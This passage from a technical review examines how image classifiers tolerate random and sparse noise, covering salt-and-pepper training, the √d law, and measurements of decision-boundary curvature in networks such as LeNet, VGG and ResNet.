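Five changes are hard to reconcile with a typical r_2* of 0.2 and a flat boundary. With random weights, even five full-range changes to the most important values would move the image only about 0.06 towards the boundary. Half of the images would have to be within that distance of the boundary, unless the weights are more concentrated than random ones or the boundary bends towards the image. Changing a value from black to white moves the image by 1, which is five times the distance to the boundary in this example, so a flat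 approximation made near the image may not hold that far away.

SparseFool's results contain another sign of this. When Modas and colleagues limited every change on ResNet-101 to about 25 grey levels, the attack needed hardly more pixels than when it could use the full range. If the boundary were flat, larger changes should have reduced the number of pixels several times over. But SparseFool doesn't always find the sparsest solution, so part of the effect may come from its search.

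Adversarial training offers limited protection against sparse attacks unless it targets them. On CIFAR-10, Modas and colleagues found that SparseFool had to change 13 pixels (1.27%) to fool an ordinary ResNet-18 and 25 (2.44%) to fool one trained against ℓ∞ perturbations. In the *σ-zero* tests, fooling two CIFAR-10 networks trained for robustness to ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks took medians of 11 and 15 changed values. Fooling two trained for robustness to ℓ1 attacks took 20 and 32, which is still no more than about 1% of the values in an image. The higher numbers for ℓ1 training make sense because the smallest ℓ1 perturbations are themselves sparse.

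### Training on corrupted pixels

Random salt-and-pepper noise is much easier to defend against than changes chosen to fool a network, because the network can be trained on examples of it. In *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with salt-and-pepper noise at densities of 5%, 10% and 20%. They also varied the share of training images that received noise, from none to all, and repeated each experiment ten times.

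On noisy test images, most of the improvement came from the first 10% of noisy training images, and adding more made little difference at any of the three densities. On clean test images, the test loss, which is higher when the network assigns less probability to the correct label, generally rose with the share of noisy training images, and rose most at 20% density. A few thousand noisy examples were therefore enough for the network to learn most of what it could about this noise, with little harm to its performance on clean images.

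The lesson may not carry over to other kinds of noise, as the training experiments with ball noise and replaced values suggested. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos et al., 2018) compared people with three ImageNet networks on twelve kinds of distortion, and people were more robust to nearly all of them. Networks trained on one distortion outperformed people on it but did very poorly on others. For example, training on salt-and-pepper noise didn't make a network robust to uniform noise. Those networks are now old, so the comparison with people may no longer hold, but the experiment showed that a network can tolerate one kind of noise well without being robust to noise in general.

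Networks can also learn from images that are almost entirely noise. In *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs*, Tahmassebpur, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on three sets of greyscale images: handwritten digits, handwritten Japanese characters and pictures of clothing. They replaced each training pixel, with probability p, by a random shade between black and white, but left the labels and test images unchanged. With 80% of the training pixels replaced, the networks classified about 70% or more of the test images correctly on all three sets. Accuracy fell to the 10% expected from guessing only when p was close to 100%.

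Averaging over many training images makes this possible, even though each image reveals little. When p is 90%, a pixel that is 0.3 brighter in one class than in another is still 0.03 brighter on average after the corruption. With 5,000 training images per class, the uncertainty in that difference is only about 0.006, because random errors in the class averages shrink with the square root of the number of images.

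To find out what the networks do with this information, Tahmassebpur and colleagues analysed networks with infinitely wide layers. Such a network's output for a test image depends on how much that image overlaps with each training image. When the training images are nearly all noise, each overlap consists of a faint trace of the clean overlap and a random error. Adding up the contributions from a class gives a score of approximately

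score for class i ≈ constant + random error + B · (1 − p) · n · (1/d) · Σ x_k · (a_k,i − a_k)

Here n is the number of training images per class, x_k is the test image's value at pixel k, a_k,i is the average clean value at that pixel in class i, and a_k is the average over all classes. B depends on the network's design but is the same for every class. The signal grows in proportion to n, while the random error grows only with √n. Larger images also help, because the random error shrinks with √d.

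The network therefore gives the test image the label of the class whose average it most resembles. The form of this rule doesn't depend on the number of layers or the exact distribution of the noise, so it should also apply when the replaced pixels are black or white. When p was about 90%, the accuracy of the real networks, which had three hidden layers of 128 units, was close to that of the class-average rule.

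This rule is a linear classifier, so the boundary between any two classes is flat. Its normal is the difference between the two classes' average images. Training with heavy corruption therefore produces the flat boundary that the half-space model assumes, but the resulting classifier ignores everything about a class except its average image.

That drawback is minor for centred digits and clothes, but it would be greater for photographs, where objects appear in many positions and colours. In the linear experiments on unit-length images, the average airplane and the average automobile were less than half as far apart as the average 4 and the average 5. The success at 80% corruption is therefore weak evidence about what an ImageNet network could learn from equally noisy pictures.

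Tahmassebpur and colleagues found that, for a given level of test noise on handwritten digits, accuracy was highest when the training images were about as corrupted as the test images, and lower when they were more heavily corrupted. At every level of training noise, accuracy was highest on clean test images.

### Architecture or training data?

Training on a few noisy images makes a ResNet-18 much more tolerant of corrupted pixels, so the low tolerance of ordinary ResNets can't be an unavoidable result of their architecture. Testing whether architecture also matters requires changing it while keeping the training data the same.

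In *ConwayNet*, Cohen and Gilmore (2026) trained a small convolutional network for handwritten digits only on clean images. They added a rule inspired by the Game of Life, a grid in which each cell lives or dies according to how many of its neighbours are alive. The rule, which training can't alter, adjusts each unit's output according to the average input around it. Averaged over Gaussian, shot and impulse noise, accuracy rose from 76.4% to 91.7%, while accuracy on clean digits fell by about one percentage point. Cohen has a commercial interest in the method through a pending patent application.

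Blurring achieves most of the gain without the Game of Life. When Cohen and Gilmore instead mixed a blurred copy of each layer's input into its output, accuracy reached 87% to 91%. To see why blurring can help so much, suppose a linear classifier has weights that vary randomly from pixel to pixel, and it first averages every pixel with its eight neighbours. The score of a smooth image hardly changes, but the length of the effective weight vector falls to a third. r_2* therefore triples, and the tolerated fraction of corrupted values rises ninefold, from 2.8% to about 25% in the earlier example. If the weights already vary slowly across the image, blurring helps little.

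In another experiment, Cohen and Gilmore replaced the pixels of the digit itself with random values, and the ordinary network's accuracy fell to 74.4%. It fell further, to 67.0%, when they replaced the same number of background pixels instead. With the added rule, the network still reached 96.3% when the noise was in the background.

A likely explanation is that clean digits always have a black background, so nothing in training discourages the network from reacting strongly to bright dots there. Training on noisy images would correct this, because the network would learn that such dots are unrelated to the label. The fixed rule has a similar effect because it limits how the network can react to isolated pixels. Architecture and training data can both raise the tolerance by making the score less sensitive to single pixels.

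How much architecture contributes depends on the network. When Cohen and Gilmore added their rule to a much deeper network on CIFAR-10, where it acted on learned features rather than directly on the image, accuracy under noise rose by less than ten percentage points. The gap between the transformer and ResNet-50 at 10% corruption is far larger, at 52 points, but determining how much of it is due to architecture would require training both networks on the same images.

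## How flat must a decision boundary be for these tolerances to hold?

If a decision boundary bends equally in every direction, the √d law holds only when the boundary's radius of curvature is at least about d times the image's distance from it, or about 150,000 times for an ImageNet photograph. A boundary that bends in only one or two directions can bend much more sharply with little effect on random-noise tolerance, because that tolerance depends mainly on the average curvature across all directions.

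### An image inside a sphere

Suppose every image within distance R of some central point has one label and every image farther out has another, so the boundary is a sphere. A photograph inside the sphere, at distance r from its surface (r is short for r_2* in this section), is R − r from the centre.

Random noise moves the photograph almost at right angles to the line from the centre. The centre, the photograph and the point where the noise reaches the sphere therefore form a right-angled triangle whose longest side is R, and Pythagoras' theorem gives the length of the noise:

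t = √(R² − (R − r)²) ≈ √(2Rr)

Noise must have a length of order √d · r to cross a flat boundary. It crosses the sphere at a shorter length whenever R is less than d·r/2, so the √d law holds only if R is at least of order d·r.

With r = 100 grey levels, d·r/2 is 7.5 million grey levels for an ImageNet photograph. Solid black and solid white images, which are as far apart as two images can be, are only about 99,000 grey levels apart. If the boundary were a sphere with a radius of half that distance, random noise would reach it at a length of about 3,100 grey levels, or 8 per pixel value. With a flat boundary that is also 100 grey levels away, the classifier tolerates random noise of 46 grey levels per pixel value at ε = 1.5%.

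Real noise is rarely at an exact right angle to the shortest route. In their 2016 paper on semi-random noise, Fawzi and colleagues solve the triangle for any angle θ between the two:

t = √((R − r)² cos²θ + 2Rr − r²) − (R − r) cos θ

At 90° this gives the length above. As R grows, it approaches r/cos θ, the distance to a flat boundary.

For the tolerance at a given ε, both effects count. Noise of length t moves the photograph towards the boundary by a random amount with standard deviation t/√d, and the bend brings the boundary closer by about t²/(2R). The label changes with probability ε when

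z · t/√d + t²/(2R) = r

where z is 2.17 for ε = 1.5%, as before. If the photograph instead lies outside a sphere that encloses the other class, the boundary bends away and the second term becomes negative. Curvature is positive when the boundary wraps around the image and negative when it bends away from it. The table gives the resulting tolerance at ε = 1.5% as a share of the tolerance for a flat boundary.

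| Radius R | Wraps around the image | Bends away from the image |
|---|---|---|
| 10 · d·r | 99% | 101% |
| d·r | 91% | 114% |
| d·r/2 | 85% | 144% |
| d·r/10 | 61% | no finite tolerance |
| d·r/100 | 26% | no finite tolerance |

The two columns differ because if a noise direction misses a sphere, increasing the noise in that direction never moves the image inside the sphere. When R is below about 0.42 · d·r, fewer than 1.5% of random directions reach the other class at any noise size.

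### Bending that differs between directions

Most decision boundaries curve more in some directions than in others. At each point, a smooth surface in d dimensions has d − 1 principal curvatures κ_i, one for each of d − 1 perpendicular directions along the surface. Each κ_i is 1 divided by the radius of the circle that fits the bend in that direction. For a sphere of radius R around the image, every κ_i is 1/R.

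Near the point closest to the image, one can approximate the boundary by a quadratic surface. If the noise moves the image sideways by y_i in direction i, the gap between image and boundary shrinks by ½κ_i·y_i². For random noise of length t, each y_i² averages t²/d, so the average change in the gap is

½ · (t²/d) · Σκ_i ≈ (t²/2) · H

where H is the mean curvature, the average of the κ_i. For the sphere, H = 1/R and the formula gives t²/(2R) again. The table therefore applies approximately to any boundary whose bending is spread over many directions, with 1/H in place of R.

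The calculation assumes only that the noise is uncorrelated and equally strong in every pixel value, so it also covers ℓ1-ball noise, ℓ∞-ball noise and the uniform model of rounding error. At the tolerance for a flat boundary with spread-out weights, all of these have the same typical length, about 179r for an ImageNet photograph at ε = 1.5%, so they require the boundary to be equally flat.

A boundary can bend even if its average curvature, H, is zero. For example, it could be shaped like a saddle, bending towards the image in half of its directions and away from it in the other half. If every bend had a radius of 1,000r, each would be 150 times as sharp as on a sphere of radius d·r. Yet at the flat-boundary tolerance, noise would typically change the gap by only about 6%, because the effects of the two kinds of bend nearly cancel.

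Sharp bends in a few directions are also hard to detect. A boundary can't curve around the image with a radius smaller than r, because part of it would then be closer to the image than r. At the flat-boundary tolerance, a single bend of that maximum sharpness reduces the gap by only about a tenth on average, so ten would close it. The change also varies more between noise draws when fewer directions bend. If k directions share the bending equally, the standard deviation of the change is √(2/k) times its average, which is 0.4% of the average when all 150,527 directions bend and 141% when only one does.

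### The 2016 curvature bound

Fawzi and colleagues derived a condition under which the √(d/m) law for semi-random noise survives on a curved boundary. Their measure of curvature, κ, uses the largest balls that fit against the boundary:

1. At a point on the boundary between two classes, find the largest ball that touches the boundary there and lies entirely in the first class's region.
2. Do the same on the other side, and keep the smaller of the two radii.
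3. Repeat for every point on the boundary, and take the smallest radius overall.
4. Divide 1 by that radius to get κ.

A flat boundary has κ = 0, and a sphere of radius R has κ = 1/R. Unlike mean curvature, κ has no sign and depends on the worst point on the boundary, even if that point is far from the image.

For two classes, their theorem requires

κ · r ≤ (0.2/ζ₂) · (m/d)

where m is the dimension of the random subspace that the attacker can search. If r_S is the length of the smallest label-changing perturbation in that subspace, then with probability at least 1 − 4δ

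(1 − 0.625A) · √ζ₁ · √(d/m) ≤ r_S / r ≤ (1 + 2.25A) · √ζ₂ · √(d/m)

with A = κ · r · ζ₂ · d/m. The factors ζ₁ and ζ₂ depend only on m and δ, and both approach 1 as m grows. At the greatest curvature that the theorem allows, A is 0.2 and the two brackets equal 0.875 and 1.45.

The proof uses two balls, one on each side of the decision boundary, that both touch it at the point nearest the image. A perturbation that enters the ball on the far side must change the label, while one that stays inside the ball on the near side cannot change it. The triangle formula then gives the distance to each ball.

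The m/d in the condition arises for the same reason as the d·r in the sphere example. A semi-random perturbation travels a distance of about √(d/m) · r. Over that distance, a bend of curvature κ changes the gap by about ½κ · (d/m) · r². This change is small compared with r only if κ·r is small compared with m/d.

With several classes, the condition applies to each pairwise boundary separately, because two of these boundaries can meet at a sharp corner even in a linear classifier. It skips classes whose boundaries are too far away to matter. For 1,000 classes and a random 1% of the dimensions of an ImageNet photograph, every bend in a nearby class's boundary must have a radius at least about 600 times the distance to that boundary. The ratio r_S/r then lies between 8.0 and 15.9 with probability at least 95%, compared with 9.2 to 11.0 for flat boundaries.

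For a single random line (m = 1), the theorem is much less useful. With δ = 5%, ζ₂ is about 1,090, so the required radius rises to about 5,400 · d·r. Random noise can have a predictable tolerance without such a flat boundary, because r_2,ε depends on the small share of directions that cross early. The theorem's requirement is stricter because its guarantee also covers lines that run nearly parallel to the boundary and travel very far before they meet it.

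### Boundaries with corners

The 2016 theorem also assumes a smooth boundary, which many networks lack. Networks such as VGG-19 use ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive ones unchanged. *The Geometry of Deep Networks* (Balestriero, Cosentino and colleagues, 2019) shows that such a network divides image space into convex cells with flat sides and computes a linear function plus a constant within each. The decision boundary between two classes is therefore made of flat pieces that join at corners where it crosses from one cell to the next.

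At a corner, no ball can touch the edge from the narrower side, so the smallest radius is zero and κ is infinite, even if the two pieces differ in direction by only a thousandth of a degree. Strictly, the 2016 theorem therefore does not apply to any ReLU network whose pairwise boundary has a corner.

Franceschi and colleagues avoid this problem with a condition that restricts where the boundary lies instead of how it bends. Let x be the image and x* the nearest boundary point in the ℓp norm. Draw two planes parallel to the boundary's tangent plane at x*. One is a fraction γ of the way from x* back to the image, and the other is equally far beyond x*. The classifier is locally approximately flat, or (γ, η)-LAF, at x if two things hold within the ℓp ball of radius η around x:

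- Every point on the image's side of the nearer plane has the image's label.
- Every point beyond the farther plane has a different label.

Between the planes, the boundary can have any shape, including corners and ripples. If γ = 0, the boundary is exactly flat within the ball, and if η is also infinite, the classifier is linear. Franceschi and colleagues add that they use the tangent plane only for convenience. At a corner, where no tangent plane exists, another plane through x* can replace it.

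Their Theorem 3 extends the result for linear classifiers to this case:

(1 − γ) · ζ₁(ε) · d^(1/p) · ‖w‖_p' / ‖w‖_2 ≤ r_p,ε / r_p* ≤ (1 + γ) · ζ₂(ε) · d^(1/p) · ‖w‖_p' / ‖w‖_2

Here w is the boundary normal at x*, and ζ₁(ε) and ζ₂(ε) are the constants from the linear theorem, not the ones in the 2016 bound. The proof applies the linear theorem to each plane. The nearer plane is (1 − γ) · r_p* from the image and the farther one is (1 + γ) · r_p* from it. The real classifier's tolerance must lie between the tolerances for these two planes.

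The theorem also requires a large enough neighbourhood:

η ≥ (1 + γ) · ζ₂(ε) · d^(1/p) · (‖w‖_p' / ‖w‖_2) · r_p*

The right-hand side is the theorem's upper limit on the noise tolerance, so the boundary must stay between the planes as far out as the noise can reach. For an ImageNet photograph with r_2* = 100 grey levels and γ = 0.1, the planes are 20 grey levels apart. At ε = 1.5%, the boundary must stay between them across a region about 40,000 grey levels wide, according to the normal approximation.

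This is hardly weaker than the sphere condition. A sphere needs a radius of order d·r/(10γ) to stay between the planes over that region, which for γ = 0.1 is about d·r. But LAF allows more freedom in the boundary's small-scale shape. A sphere of radius d·r turns by only about 0.07° over the distance the noise covers, and a ReLU boundary can make the same turn in many tiny corners or a few larger ones. It can also zigzag, as long as it stays between the planes.

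Balestriero and colleagues give a formula for the angle at each corner. The angle depends only on the directions of the two pieces' normals, so multiplying a normal by a constant leaves it unchanged. A network's score can therefore change steeply across a flat boundary or gradually across a sharply bent one, and its steepness alone doesn't determine whether LAF holds.

LAF is still stricter than random noise requires, because a boundary can fail it by bending outside the planes in a single direction. Noise 17,900 grey levels long typically moves an ImageNet photograph only 46 grey levels in any given direction, so it would seldom reach the part of the boundary outside the planes. Franceschi and colleagues note that their results also hold if the conditions are met only with high probability. At ε = 1.5%, however, exceptions for even 1% of noise draws could change the tolerance noticeably,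 so exceptions must be much rarer than that.

### The test on LeNet and VGG networks

Fawzi and colleagues compared the √(d/m) law with measurements on four networks. They trained two versions of LeNet, a small early convolutional network, one on handwritten digits and one on CIFAR-10. The other two were the ImageNet networks VGG-F and VGG-19. For each of 1,000 images per network, they divided the length of the smallest perturbation found in a random subspace by the image's estimated r_2*, and then by √(d/m), so a result of 1 means perfect agreement with the law.

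For comparison, the last column shows the calculated average and spread (one standard deviation) that a single flat boundary would give at m = d/100.

| Network | m = d/4 | m = d/16 | m = d/36 | m = d/64 | m = d/100 | Flat boundary, m = d/100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, digits | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.01 | 1.05 ± 0.34 | 1.11 ± 0.32 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.04 | 1.06 | 1.10 ± 0.19 | 1.02 ± 0.13 |
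| VGG-F | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.04 ± 0.06 | 1.00 ± 0.02 |
| VGG-19 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.04 ± 0.08 | 1.00 ± 0.02 |

All the averages lie between 1.00 and 1.10, which is impressive for a formula with no adjustable constant, but the evidence dates from 2016 and the networks are now old. With 1,000 images per network, the excess over 1 at m = d/100 is too large to be due to chance.

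The number of dimensions searched, m, explains some of it. When m is small, the length of the normal's projection onto the subspace varies a lot, and unusually short projections raise the average ratio more than long ones lower it. For the digits, m is only about 8 at d/100, and this effect alone would give an average ratio of 1.11. The measured average is lower, perhaps because several rival classes are close enough to offer shorter routes to a boundary, or because the boundary curves slightly around the images. For the VGG networks, m is about 1,500 and the effect almost vanishes, so their 4% needs another explanation.

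Imperfect search is one possible explanation. Fawzi and colleagues used a method similar to DeepFool, and if it overestimates the distance to the boundary by more within the subspace than in the full space, the ratio comes out too high. Overestimating r_2* alone would make the ratio too low.

Negative curvature would also raise the ratio. A boundary that bends away equally in all directions would need a radius of about 1,350r to produce 1.04 at d/100 by itself. With a radius that small, less than a hundredth of d·r, random noise would practically never cross the boundary, however strong it was. But Franceschi and colleagues found finite tolerances for VGG-19, close to their estimate. So the boundary can't keep bending this much as far as the noise travels unless other classes cause nearly all the label changes. It could bend this much close to the image and then level off.

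The spread for the VGG networks is three to four times what a flat boundary would give, so something other than the random choice of subspace must differ between images. It could be curvature, the number of nearby classes or the quality of the search, and an average near 1 isn't enough to distinguish between them.

Fawzi and colleagues did not calculate κ for any network, because it is hard to approximate in so many dimensions. Instead, they drew two-dimensional slices through the boundaries near sample images, each containing the shortest path to the boundary and one random direction. The boundaries looked nearly flat in these slices, except where two pairwise boundaries met. The curvature in such a slice is, on average, the boundary's mean curvature, so the slices are evidence for the kind of flatness that matters for random noise, but they do not put a limit on κ.

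### Does agreement with the law prove that the boundary is flat?

A boundary with the sharpest possible bend can pass the 2016 test, as a flat one does. A classifier can have such a boundary even if it uses only two features of a photograph, such as its overall brightness and the difference in brightness between its left and right halves. These features correspond to two perpendicular directions in image space. The distances a perturbation moves the photograph along these directions are the coordinates of a point in a plane. In this example, the label stays the same while the point is inside a circle of radius r centred on the original photograph.

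In image space, the boundary is a cylinder, circular in two dimensions and straight in the other 150,526. One principal curvature is 1/r, the highest value possible, and the rest are zero. At m = d/100, κ·r is 1, more than 500 times the limit in the 2016 theorem. The cylinder also fails the strict LAF condition once η is larger than r, because the boundary curves back past the image instead of staying between the planes.

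The curve would make little difference to an attacker limited to a random 1% of the dimensions. Any direction across the circle, when projected onto the subspace, shrinks to about a tenth of its length, so the smallest perturbation is about 10r long, as for a flat boundary. The attacker gains slightly by choosing the point on the circle whose direction has the longest projection. This lowers the average test result to about 0.98, which is closer to 1 than the result for any of the four networks at d/100.

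Random noise gives a somewhat clearer signal. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ per pixel value leaves the circle with probability exp(−r²/(2σ²)), so at ε = 1.5% the tolerated σ is 0.345r, compared with 0.461r for a flat boundary. With r = 100 grey levels, the tolerance falls from 46 grey levels to 35. This drop is larger than the average bending predicts, because the noise can also leave through the sides and back of the cylinder. But in a network with 1,000 classes, a drop of a quarter is not clear evidence of curvature, because about eight equally close flat boundaries would have the same effect.

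The 2016 test also covers only short distances from the image. At m = d/100, its perturbations are about 10r long, while random noise at ε = 1.5% is about 179r long. The effect of bending in the boundary grows with the square of the distance, so it is about 320 times as large for the noise. A spherical boundary of radius d·r/100 enclosing the image would score about 0.97 in the test, but its random-noise tolerance would be only 26% of the flat-boundary value.

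The experiments of Franceschi and colleagues on VGG-19 are therefore a stronger check on average bending, since their noise travels the full distance. If a network's tolerance at ε = 1.5% is within 30% of the value for a single flat boundary, and the bending is spread over many directions, then the mean curvature under the quadratic model is between about −1.7/(d·r) and +6/(d·r). This range assumes that only one rival class matters. Several close rivals lower the tolerance and a boundary that bends away raises it, so the two effects could offset each other and give a value near the flat prediction.

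## What do direct measurements of decision boundaries show?

Near photographs, the measured decision boundaries are almost flat in most directions and bend noticeably in a few. They bend away from the image more often than around it, and they bend in the same directions for many images. All the trained networks in these studies are fairly small or process fairly small images, and nobody has yet compared the total bending with the amount that would change a network's tolerance of random noise.

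### Measuring a bend

Curvature is measured at a single point on the boundary, which an attack such as DeepFool can find. Let F be the score of the rival class minus the score of the image's own class, so that F is zero on the boundary. The calculation has three steps:

1. Compute the gradient ∇F, the list of F's first derivatives with respect to the pixel values. It is perpendicular to the boundary.
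2. Compute the Hessian H, the table of F's second derivatives, which records how the gradient changes from place to place.
3. Choose a direction v of length 1 that runs along the boundary. The curvature in that direction is κ(v) = vᵀHv / ‖∇F‖.

For example, suppose an image has two pixels and F = x² + y² − 25, so the boundary is a circle of radius 5. At the point (3, 4), the gradient is (6, 8), which has length 10. The Hessian doubles every vector, so vᵀHv = 2 for any unit vector v. The curvature is therefore 2/10 = 1/5, which is correct for a circle of radius 5. It is positive because the boundary curves around the image's own class.

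The principal curvatures are d − 1 of the d eigenvalues of the matrix PHP / ‖∇F‖, where P removes the part of a vector that lies along the boundary normal. The remaining eigenvalue belongs to the normal and is always zero.

The Hessian has 9.4 million entries for a CIFAR-10 photograph and 22.7 billion, or about 90 gigabytes, for an ImageNet photograph. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2017) avoids storing the Hessian for large networks by averaging κ(v) over random directions. This average estimates the mean curvature, which is also the quantity that matters most for random noise.

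### Networks made of flat pieces

The decision boundary of a ReLU network consists of flat pieces, so this calculation gives zero almost everywhere and is undefined at the corners where the pieces meet. Researchers have dealt with this in two ways.

One option is to replace ReLU with a smoother function. ELU, for instance, leaves positive inputs unchanged, but its output gradually approaches −1 as inputs become more negative. The network being measured then differs slightly from the ReLU version.

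The other method, called finite differences, compares the gradients at two nearby points. Suppose a boundary has a corner every 0.01 units along some path and turns by 0.001 radians at each. Two points 0.001 apart usually lie on the same flat piece, which gives a curvature of 0, but one time in ten they lie on either side of a corner, which gives a curvature of 1. Two points 0.1 apart always have about ten corners between them and give the average curvature, 0.1. The measured curvature therefore depends on the spacing. A wide spacing is more informative for random noise, which moves an image a long way.

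### Connected regions and a few sharp bends

Before measuring curvature, Fawzi and colleagues tested whether all the images with one label lie in a single connected region. They took pairs of images that CaffeNet, an ImageNet network, labelled the same, and searched for a path between them along which the label never changed. If the midpoint of the straight line between the images had a different label, they moved it by the smallest amount that restored the original label, then repeated the process on each half.

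The search found a path for all 1,000 pairs in each of three groups: pairs of ordinary photographs, pairs in which one image got its label from an adversarial perturbation, and pairs in which one image was random noise with a small perturbation added. The search checked only sampled points along each path, so it is strong evidence of connected regions but not a proof.

However, the regions are not convex. A mixture of two images with the same label kept that label about 80% of the time, but mixtures of five or more usually lost it. In a linear classifier, every such mixture keeps the shared label. The boundaries must therefore bend somewhere between the photographs, even if they are nearly flat close to each one.

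The team measured the curvature of the decision boundary near 1,000 images for two small convolutional networks, LeNet and Network in Network (NiN), both trained on CIFAR-10. Most principal curvatures were close to zero. The rest were positive or negative, with a bias towards negative curvature, where the boundary bends away from the image.

Some of this bias is to be expected because the curvature is measured at the boundary point nearest the image. If the boundary is bumpy, that point is usually the tip of a bump, where the boundary curves away from the image on all sides. Positive curvature at that point also cannot exceed 1/r_2*, but negative curvature has no such limit. So the bias near images doesn't show that the boundary as a whole bends one way.

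An image that an attack has just pushed across the boundary lies on the other side of the same bump, so the curvature measured from it should have the opposite sign. Fawzi and colleagues used this reversal to detect adversarial perturbations. On LeNet and NiN, the sign alone correctly separated original from perturbed images in 93% to 97% of cases. One table in their paper labels the original images as positive, but their text and detection procedure both treat them as negative.

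On ImageNet networks, the method estimated the mean curvature at the image instead of at the boundary. With the best threshold, it detected over 95% of perturbations on GoogLeNet. It also recovered the original label for 92% of perturbed images on GoogLeNet, 88% on CaffeNet and 74% on VGG-19. It worked less well when the perturbations were two or five times as long, as expected of a method that relies on the nearest curved part of the boundary.

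In the 2016 test with random subspaces, LeNet's perturbations on CIFAR-10 were somewhat longer than a flat boundary would require. Negative mean curvature would also help explain this result.

A boundary can be flat in most directions and still bend enough to change the effect of random noise. That change depends on the sum of the principal curvatures, which should be small compared with 1/r_2*. Suppose a CIFAR-10 boundary is 0.1 from the image, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. If it has a curvature of −0.5 in 100 directions and is flat in the other 2,971, the sum is −50, five times as large in magnitude as 1/r_2* = 10. Under the quadratic model, random noise would then never reach an ε of 1.5%, even though the boundary is flat in 97% of the directions. Fawzi and colleagues plotted the curvatures but did not compare their sum with 1/r_2*.

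### The same directions for many images

Fawzi and colleagues also asked whether the boundary bends in the same directions near different images. They collected the most curved directions near 100 training images and extracted the 200 that these images had most in common. Near 1,000 other images, the boundary was again much more curved in the leading shared directions than in random ones. Displayed as pictures, the leading directions look like small patches of stripes.

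They then measured how much of various perturbations lies in the space spanned by these 200 directions. The last column shows the LeNet figures squared, which gives the share of each perturbation's energy in that space.

| Perturbation | Share of length, LeNet | Share of length, NiN | Share of energy, LeNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.25 | 0.25 | 6% |
| Difference between two images | 0.10 | 0.09 | 1% |
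| Slight shift of the image | 0.22 | 0.24 | 5% |
| Adversarial perturbation | 0.64 | 0.60 | 41% |

The smallest adversarial perturbation points along the boundary normal, so the last row shows that about 40% of the normal's energy lies in 6.5% of the dimensions. Curved directions run along the boundary, at right angles to the normal, but the normal tilts towards or away from a curved direction as one moves along it. Directions that are curved near one image can therefore form part of the normal near another.

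In a further test, noise confined to the 200 directions changed LeNet's labels much more often than noise outside them. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that networks are vulnerable where their boundaries are curved, but a flat boundary could also produce this difference. If the normal to a flat boundary has 41% of its energy in those directions, noise confined to them has a component along the normal about three times as large as that of equally long noise outside them.

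Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, averaged the Hessian of convolutional networks over many images for each class and extracted the most curved directions. When they removed everything else from the images, a relatively small number of these directions was often enough to preserve most of the network's accuracy. The flattest directions contributed little. Adversarial perturbations also lay mostly in the directions that were useful for classification.

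Moving an image far enough along one of the positively curved directions made the network assign it to the class associated with that direction, almost regardless of what the picture showed. Adding a faint diamond pattern, for example, changed the network's label for a deer to "frog". Subtracting such a pattern usually had the same effect as adding it. A single flat boundary can't produce this result, because if adding a pattern moves an image towards the boundary, subtracting it moves the image away. Jetley and colleagues suggest that networks learn to ignore the sign of a pattern because a black bird and a white bird against a blue sky are both birds.

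Their definition of "curvature" is looser than the one above. They did not remove the part of the Hessian along the normal or divide by the length of the gradient, so their ranking reflects how the scores bend as well as how the boundary bends. They got similar results without second derivatives, by stacking the DeepFool perturbations of many images and extracting the directions they shared.

They argue that a defence therefore can't simply discard the vulnerable directions. They tested this on AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, by shrinking 227-pixel-wide images to 100 pixels and enlarging them again, which reduced accuracy from 57.8% to 48.1%. Perturbations designed for the original network then changed only 42% of labels instead of all of them. But perturbations ten times as long, still only about 1.5% of the length of the images, changed 88%.

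### Universal perturbations and the random-normal model

In 2017, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reported universal adversarial perturbations, single patterns that change a network's label for a large share of images. Jetley and colleagues describe these patterns as typically much larger than a perturbation designed for one image, but still meaningless to people. Some also work on networks they weren't designed for.

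Universal perturbations are evidence that the boundary normals of different images are not independent random directions. If they were independent, a pattern built from one set of images would work no better than random noise on a new image, and would have to be hundreds of times as long as r_2* to change an ImageNet label. A short pattern that works on many new images must have a substantial component along many of their normals, or along directions in which the boundaries curve towards the images.

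The √d law for Gaussian noise still holds given this finding. Gaussian noise is equally strong in every direction, so its effect does not depend on whether images share a normal. The comparison between ℓ1 and ℓ∞ noise also still holds, provided the shared normals are spread over many pixels. Stripes that cover part of an image meet this condition reasonably well.

The random-normal model is much less reliable for patterned noise. Dithering with a repeating grid could produce errors that resemble the stripes a network responds to, and would then do more damage than random noise of the same length. Plain rounding leaves broad bands of error in smooth areas, which look more like the difference between two photographs. For LeNet and NiN, differences between photographs have only about a sixth as much energy as random noise in the shared curved directions. This might make plain rounding unusually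 harmless, but none of these studies measured the rounding error's component along the normal.

### Random networks

In theory, a deep network could have a far more curved boundary. *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (Poole, Lahiri and colleagues, 2016) studied networks with random weights, 1,000 units in each layer and tanh activations, which smoothly map every number into the range from −1 to 1. The paper took a flat boundary at the last layer and computed its shape in terms of the inputs to earlier layers. Some of the boundary's principal curvatures grew exponentially with the number of layers in between.

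The cause is repeated stretching and bending. On average, each layer multiplies the squared length of a small change by a stretch factor, χ₁. If χ₁ is 2, ten layers make the change about 32 times as long. A gentle bend at the last layer then corresponds to a much tighter one in the input, and each layer adds bends of its own.

This growth occurs when the random weights are large enough to make χ₁ greater than 1, which Poole and colleagues call the chaotic regime. When χ₁ is less than 1, nearby inputs become more alike from layer to layer. They measured curvature at boundary points that they reached from random starting points, but training can change the weights so that the boundary stays simple near real images. Their chart shows only the four largest and four smallest of the 999 curvatures at each layer, and large positive and negative curvatures can cancel in the mean.

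Random networks have been proposed as a baseline for judging what training does. Measuring the decision boundaries of a trained network and a random one of the same design, at the same distance from the same images, would show how much of the boundaries' flatness comes from training. Fawzi and colleagues did not make this comparison.

### Fifty perpendicular directions

*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed measurements. It compares an ordinary and an adversarially trained version of two networks, ResNet-50 and the much larger WideResNet-70-16, on 100 correctly classified CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class.

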